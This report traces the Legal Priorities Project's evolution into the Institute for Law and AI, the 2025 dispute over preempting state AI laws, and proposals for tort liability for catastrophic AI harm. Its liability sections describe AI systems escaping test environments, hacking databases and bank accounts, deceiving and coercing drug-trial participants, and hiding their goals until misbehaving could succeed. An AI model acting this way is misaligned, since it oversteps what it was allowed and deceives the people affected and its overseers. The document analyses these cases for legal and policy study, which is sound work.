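Most of the inputs used to rank legal questions are guesses. Tractability is especially hard to estimate in law because an article's influence depends on judges and legislators its author may never meet. Reinstein and Dylan R. think a timely subject makes it easier to predict whether such people will read a paper, but not what they will do with it. Their example of influential scholarship is the 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis set out a right to privacy. Nobody in 1890 could have sensibly scored the article's chances of influencing a case like the one in 1965, when the US Supreme Court recognized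 a married couple's right to use contraception on privacy grounds.

80,000 Hours replies that explicit estimates make people state their assumptions, which lets others criticize them, and that some differences between problems are so large that even rough figures can reveal them. Its own scores suggest that work on some problems is 10,000 times more effective than work on others, but its staff do not believe the real differences are that large, and they combine the scores with other evidence and common sense. This reply is a good defence of using INT to rule out weak options, but a much poorer one of using it to rank two promising legal questions, because the difference between them may be smaller than the error in the estimates.

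*Against neglectedness*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the terms that cancel out in the formula add nothing to it, and that neglectedness misleads when people treat it as a merit in its own right. A donor who gives $100 to a charity that has already received $100,000 increases its resources by 0.1 per cent. A donor who gives $200 to one that has received $1 million increases them by 0.02 per cent, despite giving twice as much. If nobody has yet worked on a problem, calculating the percentage increase means dividing by zero.

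When the critic showed 80,000 Hours a draft, its staff answered that tractability is an elasticity, a measure of how progress responds to a percentage change in resources. Their answer is arithmetically sound, since tractability and neglectedness refer to the same starting level of resources and are only useful together. But people who use the tests informally can count one advantage twice. A lawyer might call catastrophic liability tractable because nobody has answered the easy questions yet, and then give it further credit for being neglected. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this risk, and Bliss's account of the project's reasoning reads much more like the informal version than the numerical one.

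To avoid extreme scores, 80,000 Hours assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. That minimum would be far too high for a single legal question, since the Legal Priorities Project spent little more than that on all its activities in 2022. A question's neglectedness also depends on how broadly the researcher defines it. Few scholars seem to have written about "liability for AI catastrophes", but tort scholars have studied "liability for dangerous products" for generations, and some of what they know must apply to AI. 80,000 Hours would usually exclude such indirect work from the neglectedness score and lower the tractability score instead. It also warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

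Diminishing returns may not hold for every legal question either. The critic points to problems on which partial progress is worth little until somebody completes the work. A model statute is one example, since even well-drafted clauses protect nobody if the legislature rejects the bill. Early work can also make later work more valuable. A scholar who clarifies the definitions, for instance, makes it easier for the next one to write a usable rule. 80,000 Hours maintains that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problems. For all-or-nothing projects, it treats a 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem as equivalent to solving 10 per cent of it for certain, which works only if someone can estimate that chance.

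The critic also argues that a few unusually suitable people often achieve most of the progress. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied in the comments that its framework scores personal fit separately, which can change the result by a factor of up to 100. An experienced employment lawyer may therefore do more good on hiring discrimination than on catastrophic liability, even if the general ranking is correct. Personal fit matters more in law than the project's early emphasis on choosing topics might suggest, because expertise in one body of law takes years to build and does not transfer easily to another.

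Scholars may also have neglected a question because it is a bad one. They might avoid catastrophic AI liability because there are no cases to analyze, or because a bankrupt company could not pay the damages. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it. For example, it says that few scientists study how to prevent ageing partly because many believe the problem is very hard, which counts against working on it now. It suggests checking whether markets, governments or other people trying to do good would be expected to solve a problem. One obvious reason for the neglect of dangers to future generations is that future people cannot vote or pay for research. The way law reviews select articles might be another. Neither reason shows that a particular legal question has a useful answer, so a researcher still needs to ask specialists why they have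 not studied it.

INT may also favor whatever people can quantify. 80,000 Hours measures importance in units such as years of healthy life, economic output and reductions in the risk of extinction. Its table treats a 0.01 per cent reduction in that risk as equal to saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. The table has no column for equal treatment or human dignity, so an unfair rejection by a hiring algorithm counts mainly through its effect on the applicant's well-being. 80,000 Hours replies that people with different values can define importance differently, and that it designed the framework partly for work that lacks good data on results, such as political advocacy and original research.

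The method favors problems to which someone can attach a very large number, however uncertain, because multiplying by that number outweighs the other factors. In the project's case, the bias was not towards problems with good data, since there are far better statistics on discrimination in hiring than on AI catastrophes. A researcher can reduce the bias towards large numbers by checking whether a ranking changes when importance is cut to a tenth, as the ranking in the table above did.

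### Ranking legal articles by their impact

INT is a way to compare questions before anyone has answered them. The Unjournal, which pays experts to publish evaluations of research, has explored how to find finished legal articles that could do a lot of good and then judge their quality. In their 2024 proposal for The Unjournal, Reinstein and Dylan R. thought public reviews by experts could be especially valuable in a field where students choose most of the leading articles, and that judges and lawyers might even cite the reviews.

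Evaluating legal arguments is harder than checking an economist's data. A law professor told Reinstein and Dylan R. that law may have less of a "ground truth", and evaluators from rival schools of interpretation could just repeat their disagreements. The two still thought useful evaluation was possible. They gave the example of Gabriel Weil's argument that tort law should treat some AI as abnormally dangerous. Reviewers could check whether Weil had read the precedents correctly and, separately, whether the claims about AI's dangers were accurate. Reinstein and Dylan R. expected the process to take about six months per paper and to pay each evaluator about $450.

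The Unjournal did not go ahead with the work, explaining in 2026 that it was still looking for a senior or mid-career legal scholar to help lead it. A similar shortage had held back the Legal Priorities Project's hiring. In June 2026 The Unjournal released a prototype, *Legal Scholarship Candidates*, which uses AI to find and score articles from leading law reviews, specialist journals and online collections of drafts. The scores reflect whether a paper addresses a subject such as AI safety, animal welfare, global health or the rule of law; could influence courts, regulators or advocates; advances legal reasoning or the design of institutions; and makes specific claims that an expert could assess.

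A high score means that an expert review would be valuable, not that the paper is good. The criteria resemble importance and tractability, but none of them measures neglectedness. The prototype is also less neutral between causes than INT is in principle, because its themed searches start from subjects that The Unjournal has chosen, including AI liability, compute governance and law-following AI. A paper on hiring discrimination could still appear through the general search of law reviews, but no themed search covers that subject. The Unjournal has not yet calibrated the scores against human decisions and describes them as "rough triage". It has asked readers to rate the papers so that it can make the comparison.

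## The turn to AI and American law after 2022

At the start of 2023, the Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of 6.7 full-time staff and an agenda that covered topics from engineered pandemics to space governance. By the end of 2025, it had become the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), with 28 staff who worked only on AI. The staff had explained much of this change in their report on 2022.

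### Why the agenda narrowed

The Legal Priorities Project's staff had moved AI up their ranking partly because they expected very powerful systems sooner. This also changed which work seemed worth doing. A law review article can take a year or more to reach print, so they planned more reports and short introductions that officials could use quickly. They cut back on surveys of law professors, which they had designed when they thought there was more time to build a field. They also decided not to start any new major projects on the general legal protection of future generations.

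The same reasoning led them to American law. If powerful AI arrived soon, a company in the United States would probably build it, so American rules would matter most. The staff named four subjects:

- Compute governance, which means regulating AI through the specialized chips and computing power that developers need.
- Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Lawyers disagree about whether it also protects a company whose chatbot writes the harmful text itself.
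- The First Amendment, which could limit what a government may forbid AI developers to publish or force them to disclose.
- The major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides an issue of great economic or political importance. An agency that wanted to regulate frontier models under an old statute might fail this test.

A lawyer could work on any of these issues without a view about the far future, since they would arise just as readily in a dispute over deepfakes. This made the project's work less distinctive but easier for other lawyers to use.

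The staff openly gave a further reason, which was that legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to explicitly longtermist work since the collapse of FTX. The collapse probably explains the later change of language better than the choice of AI. The move towards AI began in 2022, and the staff still justified it by existential risk, so they kept the longtermists' concerns but stopped trying to persuade lawyers of longtermism first.

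The staff also worried about funding, since the project had relied mainly on large grantmakers in the effective altruism community and some of those were giving less. They wanted more varied donors but conceded that such donors are hard to find for neglected topics, almost by definition. They also discussed selling research services to organizations concerned with advanced AI.

They remained cautious about politics because they feared polarizing the subject or helping to entrench a bad policy. They thought they were better placed to provide research than to persuade policymakers, and they planned to join existing policy efforts rather than launch their own. Within two years, their successors were drafting model legislation and briefing congressional staff.

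### A new name and a new description

The report on 2022 mentions GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, but still uses the old name, so the name changed after that release. The legal entity never changed. Charity Navigator's *Legal Priorities Inc* still lists the charity under its original name, beside LawAI's current mission statement.

The founders had launched the project in 2020 to find the most important legal questions. In the 2022 report, the staff described their work as research that "mitigates existential risk and promotes the flourishing of future generations". LawAI now introduces itself, in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, as an independent think tank on the legal challenges of AI, with the aims of "security, welfare, and the rule of law". In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the phrase "existential risk" appears in a former fellow's biography but not in the mission.

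The institute's account of its origins has also changed. The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* traces the idea to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. LawAI's introduction does not mention the group. It begins with the founders meeting at the school in 2019 and describes how they explored pandemic preparedness and institutional design before concluding that AI was "the highest-priority legal challenge of our time".

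A congressional aide who read only the current description would not learn why these lawyers first took up AI. The description is accurate about what they do now, and an aide can check an argument about a statute without knowing the writer's philosophy. The omission matters more for choices that no one can check against a text, such as which bills to analyze.

### What the institute does now

One of LawAI's three research teams, US Law and Policy, studies what powers regulators already have, how computing power could serve as a basis for regulation, and how liability and insurance would work for AI. Two of these subjects closely resemble ones listed in the 2022 report, but Section 230 is no longer a separate line of work.

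The EU Law team focuses on the provisions of the European Union's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It is writing a detailed legal commentary on those provisions with the University of Cambridge, where Winter is now an assistant professor. Winter also advised the European AI Office, which oversees those rules, on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

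The third team, Legal Frontiers, is the part of LawAI that most resembles the old project. It works on ideas that no legislature is yet considering, the best known of which is that AI agents should obey the law. Its researchers have also asked whether states could build agents that comply with treaties, and whether a president could use AI to govern without the officials who now carry out orders and can refuse them.

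The institute's fellowships have grown faster than its staff. LawAI received 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 the year before, which it reports as a 9.5-fold increase. The 2025 total includes a new winter programme, and applications for the summer fellowship alone rose a little less than eightfold, to 4,971. Some of the people it trains now go into government. Two former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more had accepted jobs there for 2026. Those who left the Legal Priorities Project in 2022 mostly went to other nonprofits.

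LawAI has had difficulty hiring senior scholars, so it also offers affiliations that let professors contribute expertise without giving up a secure post. It lists law professors such as Peter Salib and Alan Rozenshtein as visiting senior fellows, and others at universities including Fordham and Alabama as research affiliates. An affiliation alone does not show that LawAI or a longtermist donor pays a professor's salary.

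LawAI's ties to OpenAI have loosened. O'Keefe and Leung, the two directors who worked for OpenAI, left LawAI's board in September 2023. O'Keefe has since left OpenAI and become LawAI's director of research.

### The money

The tax filings summarized in ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* show how close the organization came to running out of money as it changed direction.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
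|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | $106,111 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | $727,798 |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $6,023,466 |

At the end of 2023, LawAI had enough money left for about ten weeks of spending at that year's rate. Its revenue then rose eightfold. It spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 71 per cent of it on staff. Nearly all the income in its filings came from donations, but it also earned $92,650 from services in 2023, its first income of that kind, and $151,273 in 2024.

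Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which collects grants from donors' tax filings, lists $4,974,689 from National Philanthropic Trust in 2024, almost two-thirds of the contributions LawAI received that year. The trust manages donor-advised funds, which let a donor give money to the trust, take a tax deduction immediately and recommend a charity later. The trust has to name the charity in its public filing, but not the donor. Vanguard Charitable, which works in the same way, gave another $245,000.

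The grants under the names of known funders of existential-risk work were much smaller. Good Ventures gave $75,000 for the summer fellowship, which matches the amount and purpose of a grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gave $15,000 for research on designing institutions for global governance.

National Philanthropic Trust's only earlier grant, in 2023, was for $34,000, exactly what Open Philanthropy recommended for the project's research on lawsuits in South Asia. Open Philanthropy may therefore have channeled money through the trust, but the matching amounts do not show who funded the later grant, which was almost 150 times as large. Public filings do not show whether most of the 2024 money came from effective altruist grantmakers, as the project's early income had.

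### Other ways of paying for lawyers

Donors could also fund a law school directly. Longterm Wiki's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* reports, in its grant description, that Open Philanthropy gave the school $1,536,222. Edward Parson and Richard Re, who already taught there, planned to hire two fellows for three years to write papers and hold workshops on governing advanced AI. The grant was nearly as large as the Legal Priorities Project's total spending in 2021 and 2022 combined. It gave the work the standing of a well-known university and the supervision of established scholars, but the fellows' positions were temporary, and a law school cannot drop its other subjects when a donor's priorities change.

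Open Philanthropy also recommended $846,265 for the Vista Institute for AI Policy, to cover running costs and work to build an academic field in AI law and policy. That is three times the combined value of its three published grants to the Legal Priorities Project. Unless Open Philanthropy also funded the large 2024 grant, it put far more into these two efforts than into the Legal Priorities Project, which began the field.

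The Center for Law and AI Risk relies on law professors who keep their university jobs. Salib, one of its directors, is also a visiting fellow at LawAI. The Centre for the Governance of AI, an existing policy organization, instead hired lawyers, including Koessler and Schuett from the Legal Priorities Project. Schuett, who now uses the surname Freund, still sits on LawAI's board. Because of these overlaps, counting institutions overstates the size of the field.

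Lawsuits attracted much less funding. The $34,000 grant for South Asia paid for research into possible cases, not for bringing them. A law school or think tank can use a grant to produce papers within a year or two, but a litigator needs a client, a legal claim and often a harm that has already happened.

### The fight over state AI laws

LawAI's clearest chance to affect policy came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, and it usually replaces the state rules with a federal one. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them.

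The sponsors put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, each provision of such a bill must either change federal spending or revenue or be a necessary condition of some spending. A change in spending or revenue must be more than a side effect of some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether provisions comply.

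In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, which LawAI republished, Weil (2025) argued that the House version failed this test. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a higher minimum wage in a budget bill, even though it would have substantially affected the budget. A ban on state AI laws had a much weaker connection to federal spending. Weil thought only extraordinary pressure could get the ban past the parliamentarian.

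Senator Ted Cruz's committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on $500 million of new money for AI and broadband, which it added to an existing $42.45 billion programme for extending internet access. The parliamentarian approved this version in June. Weil had analyzed a different text, but many people in Washington had also expected the rewritten provision to fail.

The argument then turned to how much money a state would risk by regulating AI. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that only the new $500 million was affected (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*). Bullock and Arnold (2025) disagreed in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for LawAI. One clause applied only to new money, but another allowed the Commerce Department to take back "grant funds" from any state that broke the moratorium, without limiting this to new grants. A state that accepted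 a small part of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium could therefore lose its whole share of the $42.45 billion.

States that refused the new money might still be affected. If the department took back an old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state could get the money again only by accepting the moratorium. Bullock and Arnold also thought that companies could probably enforce the moratorium themselves, because the draft flatly prohibited states from enforcing AI laws, and in a 1992 case about airline fares the Supreme Court had allowed private parties to sue under similar wording.

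Arnold and Bullock (2025) turned both points into procedural objections in a 26 June memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*. They argued that a grant could require a state to promise not to enforce AI laws, but could not require it to let an AI company sue the state, because the company was not a party to the grant and its lawsuit had nothing to do with spending. They added that the drafters could fix both problems by amendment.

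People outside the institute used this work almost immediately. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quoted the commentary twice in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*. They argued that poor rural states would have to give in, while California and New York could afford to refuse. When Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and other laws, Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* relied on LawAI's summary of the changes. According to that summary, the exceptions would probably fail to protect the laws they were meant to save, because those laws also had to avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

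The parliamentarian reopened the question on 26 June and advised Cruz to rewrite the provision. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

LawAI reports that it became the "go-to advisor" on these questions, that it briefed congressional staff and that its memos circulated widely. The Heritage authors and Obsolete both quoted its analysis, which confirms that people on different sides of politics found it useful, but not that it changed the result. The Center for American Progress, in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), made the same argument about the $42.45 billion in the same week, and so did a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) credits governors, attorneys general, religious organizations, unions and more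 than 100 groups for consumers and children. It also reports that warnings about the broadband money led the parliamentarian to look harder at the provision, but does not mention LawAI.

The Legal Priorities Project's staff used to ask what would have happened without their work. By that test, LawAI probably improved the argument more than it affected the vote. Others had already found the main flaw, and the opposition was broad enough to defeat the moratorium on political grounds alone. Fewer people had made the point about private lawsuits, but nobody has shown that it influenced the parliamentarian.

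President Trump next tried to counter state AI laws without Congress. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) examines the order he signed on 11 December. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so Trump told federal officials to challenge them in court, withhold grants from states that had them, and look for existing federal powers that might override them.

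The order suggested that government lawyers invoke the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from interfering too much with trade across their borders. Bullock thought this would probably fail against the best-known AI safety laws. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court generally limited the doctrine to laws that deliberately favor a state's own businesses. Opponents of state AI laws prefer a 1970 case that allows a challenge when a law's burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. In that case, the Court struck down a rule requiring growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona. But it distinguished that rule from safety laws, and Bullock doubted that judges would overrule a legislature's view of what safety is worth.

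Bullock was less sure about the grants. Federal officials could try to withhold more than $21 billion of broadband money intended for purposes other than building networks. States could reply that Congress never made the money depend on their AI laws. A month earlier, a federal court in Rhode Island had accepted a similar argument against the Transportation Department, which had tried to make grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. The broadband statute makes a challenge harder, however, because it lets courts overturn decisions about the grants only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock concluded that nobody knew who would win, and that the prospect of waiting years for the money might make some states drop their bills.

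A draft of the order, leaked in November, dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion" and criticized California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The signed order did neither, and Bullock lowered the estimated likelihood of a federal attack on SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". LawAI had criticized the draft before the signing, but the White House had its own reasons to soften it, since its July 2025 AI plan had taken catastrophic risks seriously.

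The first lawsuit took an approach that Bullock had not discussed. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that the department relied on the Equal Protection Clause and argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by considering race, sex and religion. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May, and the dispute over what was left continued in October. The argument could threaten other state discrimination laws, but it has little bearing on a law such as SB 53.

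Bullock had also proposed a compromise in which Congress would override narrow categories of state law and pass substantial federal rules in exchange. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 followed a similar pattern. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. The resemblance is weak evidence of LawAI's influence, because Jay Obernolte, one of the draft's two sponsors, had said in February 2025 that Congress could not "preempt something with nothing".

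The compromise has not ended the dispute. One safety group told reporters that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A three-year override was still in dispute in December, when Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on a Washington panel about whether Congress should override state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he criticized the proposed Frontier AI Act's three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, wanted one standard for all 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also favored a federal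 law, if it matched the strongest protections states had already passed.

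## Liability for catastrophic AI harm

The dispute over state AI laws was partly about who should pay when an AI system injures someone. Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, supported the 2025 moratorium because he thought differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, replied in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that the moratorium risked leaving a regulatory vacuum. Weil had argued for more than a year that liability should be the main way to govern frontier AI.

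Most liability for injuries comes from tort law, which lets people sue whoever harmed them. State judges have developed this law case by case, so it covers a new technology before any legislature acts. It also discourages carelessness, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

The threat of liability gives a company less reason to take precautions when a disaster could cause more harm than the company can pay for. Suppose that an AI company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm (the figures are invented). The expected harm is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending $500 million to eliminate the risk. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million, a fifth of what the precaution costs. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". Liability would also be unenforceable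 after a disaster that killed everyone, because no plaintiffs, defendants or courts would remain.

### What an injured person can claim today

Under negligence, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they must pay even if they were careful. *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's essay for general readers, gives the examples of flying rubble from a neighbor's dynamite and a bite from a neighbor's pet tiger. Under products liability, commercial sellers must pay for injuries caused by defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of compensation, as punishment or deterrence.

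Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers at present. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan and two colleagues had earlier written a guide for developers and policymakers on developers' legal exposure.

The research organization RAND published that guide, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, in 2024. In it, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey concluded that developers face considerable liability, especially if they skip precautions common in their industry. Courts treat industry custom as strong evidence of what reasonable care requires, so if most leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, one that does not will have trouble defending itself. Safety-minded companies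 can therefore raise the legal standard for their competitors by publishing their own procedures. The three also warned that a disaster affecting many states could lead to suits under many different sets of rules, and that the damages could bankrupt a developer.

Three hypothetical cases in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, show how a negligence claim might arise:

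- Researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes their test environment and damages millions of machines.
- A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
- A criminal uses a model without adequate safeguards to build a worm that the criminal could not have built alone.

Something close to the first case has since happened. Ramakrishnan cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's online database.

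In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil points out that a plaintiff suing for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that courts do not accept "don't build it" as one. This matters most for the newest systems, because if nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system safe, its developer could take every known precaution, cause great harm and owe nothing under negligence law.

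### Weil's proposal

In a January 2024 draft article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed a response that combines strict liability, a new use of punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

Strict liability would come from the existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities, which covers uncommon activities that remain very risky even when everyone takes care. Weil would apply the rule to training and deploying AI systems that their developers cannot predict or control. Henson (2024) also argues for strict liability in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, reasoning that AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do. The Legal Priorities Project had recommended a narrower form of strict liability to the US Senate, covering harm from AI used in attacks on critical infrastructure or with certain high-risk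 weapons.

Strict liability alone would not help with a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that suggest a larger danger. In his main example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. They become ill and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but it evidently misjudged its system, and a system with more ambitious goals might have hidden them until it could do far more damage. The punitive damages would make the company pay for having taken that risk.

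Under the insurance requirement, a developer would need more coverage as its systems became more dangerous. A company that could not get an affordable policy could not train or deploy the system, although Weil would let it set aside enough of its own capital instead.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $19,783 to Touro for Weil's research on AI governance. According to Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, the money was for a research assistant, extra travel and other research costs. The grant was small compared with those that funded whole organizations, and Weil was already a professor. He has since become a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI, which has republished several of his articles. The core of his proposal has not changed, and a Harvard College notice for a talk in February 2026 lists the same three elements. The article is now titled *Closing the AI Accountability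 Gap*, and the Oregon Law Review is due to publish it in 2027, three years after the first draft.

### Calculating the punitive damages

The aim is for the damages a developer expects to pay to roughly equal the harm it can expect to cause. Suppose a company is about to release a model, and the only lawsuit it could face is one like the drug trial case.

| Invented figures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe nobody could pay for | 1 in 10,000 |
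| Harm from the catastrophe | $1 trillion |
| Expected uncompensable harm | $100 million |
| Chance of a case the company could pay for | 1 in 10 |
| Compensation in that case | $20 million |
| Punitive damages to add | $100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion |

The company has a one-in-ten chance of paying the $1 billion, so its expected payment is $100 million, which equals the expected uncompensable harm. Dividing the $100 million by 0.1 is necessary because nine times out of ten the company runs the same risk and no case arises.

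The punitive damages can give the company a financial reason to take a precaution it would otherwise skip. Suppose a $40 million precaution would halve the chances of both the catastrophe and the smaller case. With compensation alone, the precaution saves the company an expected $1 million, which is far less than it costs. With the punitive damages added, it saves an expected $51 million.

Weil's own formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), divides the damages among plaintiffs:

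S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected uncompensable harm.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensation.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the defendant could expect to cause.
- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average for all compensable injuries.

In the example, CT is one-tenth of $20 million, or $2 million. With a single type of case, EP equals EA, so the last factor is 1. The formula gives $100 million × (20 ÷ 2) × 1 = $1 billion, the same result as the simple division.

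The match depends on CT being the harm expected in advance, as Weil defines it. But Weil also says that estimating CT amounts to working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $20 million, the punitive damages are only $100 million, and the company expects to pay $10 million for a $100 million risk.

A worked example in Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) also leaves out the probability of a lawsuit. In the example, an AI system causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 trial participants, and it also posed a 0.2 per cent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected uncompensable harm is $2 billion, so each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages. That amount is right only if a lawsuit was certain. If the chance of a lawsuit was one in ten, each participant would need to get $200 million.

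The division also stops a company from lowering its expected payment by preventing only the smaller accidents. If the company halves the chance of a lawsuit without making the catastrophe less likely, the punitive damages double to $2 billion and its expected payment stays at $100 million. If the award were fixed at $100 million, the expected payment would fall by half even though the catastrophe was just as likely.

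The last part of the formula, EP, raises damages for plaintiffs whose injuries are closely connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. A patient made ill by an AI system's deliberate deception would probably receive more than one made equally ill by a simple dosage error.

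N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behavior, could list the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would assess whether the model was capable of it and, if so, estimate how likely the model was to do it. The total would be a minimum, because the evaluators might miss some of the ways.

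### If there are few near misses

Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if catastrophes are likely to happen without smaller accidents first. In the example, the punitive damages would have to be $10 billion if the chance of a lawsuit were 1 in 100, and $100 billion if it were 1 in 1,000. A company able to pay $50 billion could not pay in full if the chance were below 1 in 500, so the judgment-proof problem would return in the smaller case that was meant to solve it.

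Compulsory insurance solves only part of this problem. If a developer underestimates its chance of being sued, a cautious insurer can correct for that. But insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay, and a catastrophe that leads to no lawsuit produces no claims. If near misses are rare, premiums will be too low as well.

Weil sees no strong reason to expect so few warnings, and the OpenAI escape of 2026 somewhat supports that view. The escape is weaker evidence about the most worrying systems, since an AI system that can plan ahead might behave well until misbehaving could succeed. An economic model by Chen et al. also gives mixed support. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can benefit society, but that regulation can work better than liability for extreme risks.

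### What courts can award

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which would be hard to prove against most AI developers. Courts are also reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and in Weil's drug trial example the ratio is 200 to 1. There is no precedent for basing the award on a disaster that did not happen. Judges could not easily make an exception for AI alone, so they would have to change the rules for every kind of injury. Weil thinks state courts have the power to do this but expects that legislation is more likely.

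In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) adds that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also doubts that courts could find enough small harms linked to catastrophic risks, or estimate the links consistently. A company facing such unpredictable awards might benefit more from spending money on good lawyers than on safety research.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be, depends on some estimate of the danger. A jury would at least know how a particular system had failed. This advantage is limited because, under Weil's formula, the jury must judge the risk by what the company knew or should have known at the time. The accident can help experts decide which dangers to examine, but they are not supposed to treat it as a reason to raise their probability estimates.

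### Can insurers price the risk?

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a LawAI paper written partly by staff of the Aioi insurance group, accepts that damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars may be more than insurers can cover. It still favors compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, with punitive damages for risks that insurance cannot cover. For more ordinary AI accidents, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of harm seen so far.

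Demand for insurance also depends on liability. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI said that companies would have little reason to buy coverage for harms they did not expect to pay for.

The main precedent is nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance but limited their liability, leaving the public to bear any losses above that limit. Trout draws on the act in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) to propose that developers alone should be strictly liable for certain AI catastrophes, up to a cap. The cap would keep the risk insurable, and Trout would set it well above what the developer could pay from its own funds.

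Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power because engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, while nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI. A cap would limit developers' liability for the risks that most need their attention. The disagreement is partly about what liability is for. A cap makes sense if the aim is to ensure that victims get paid, but much less if it is to prevent the worst outcomes.

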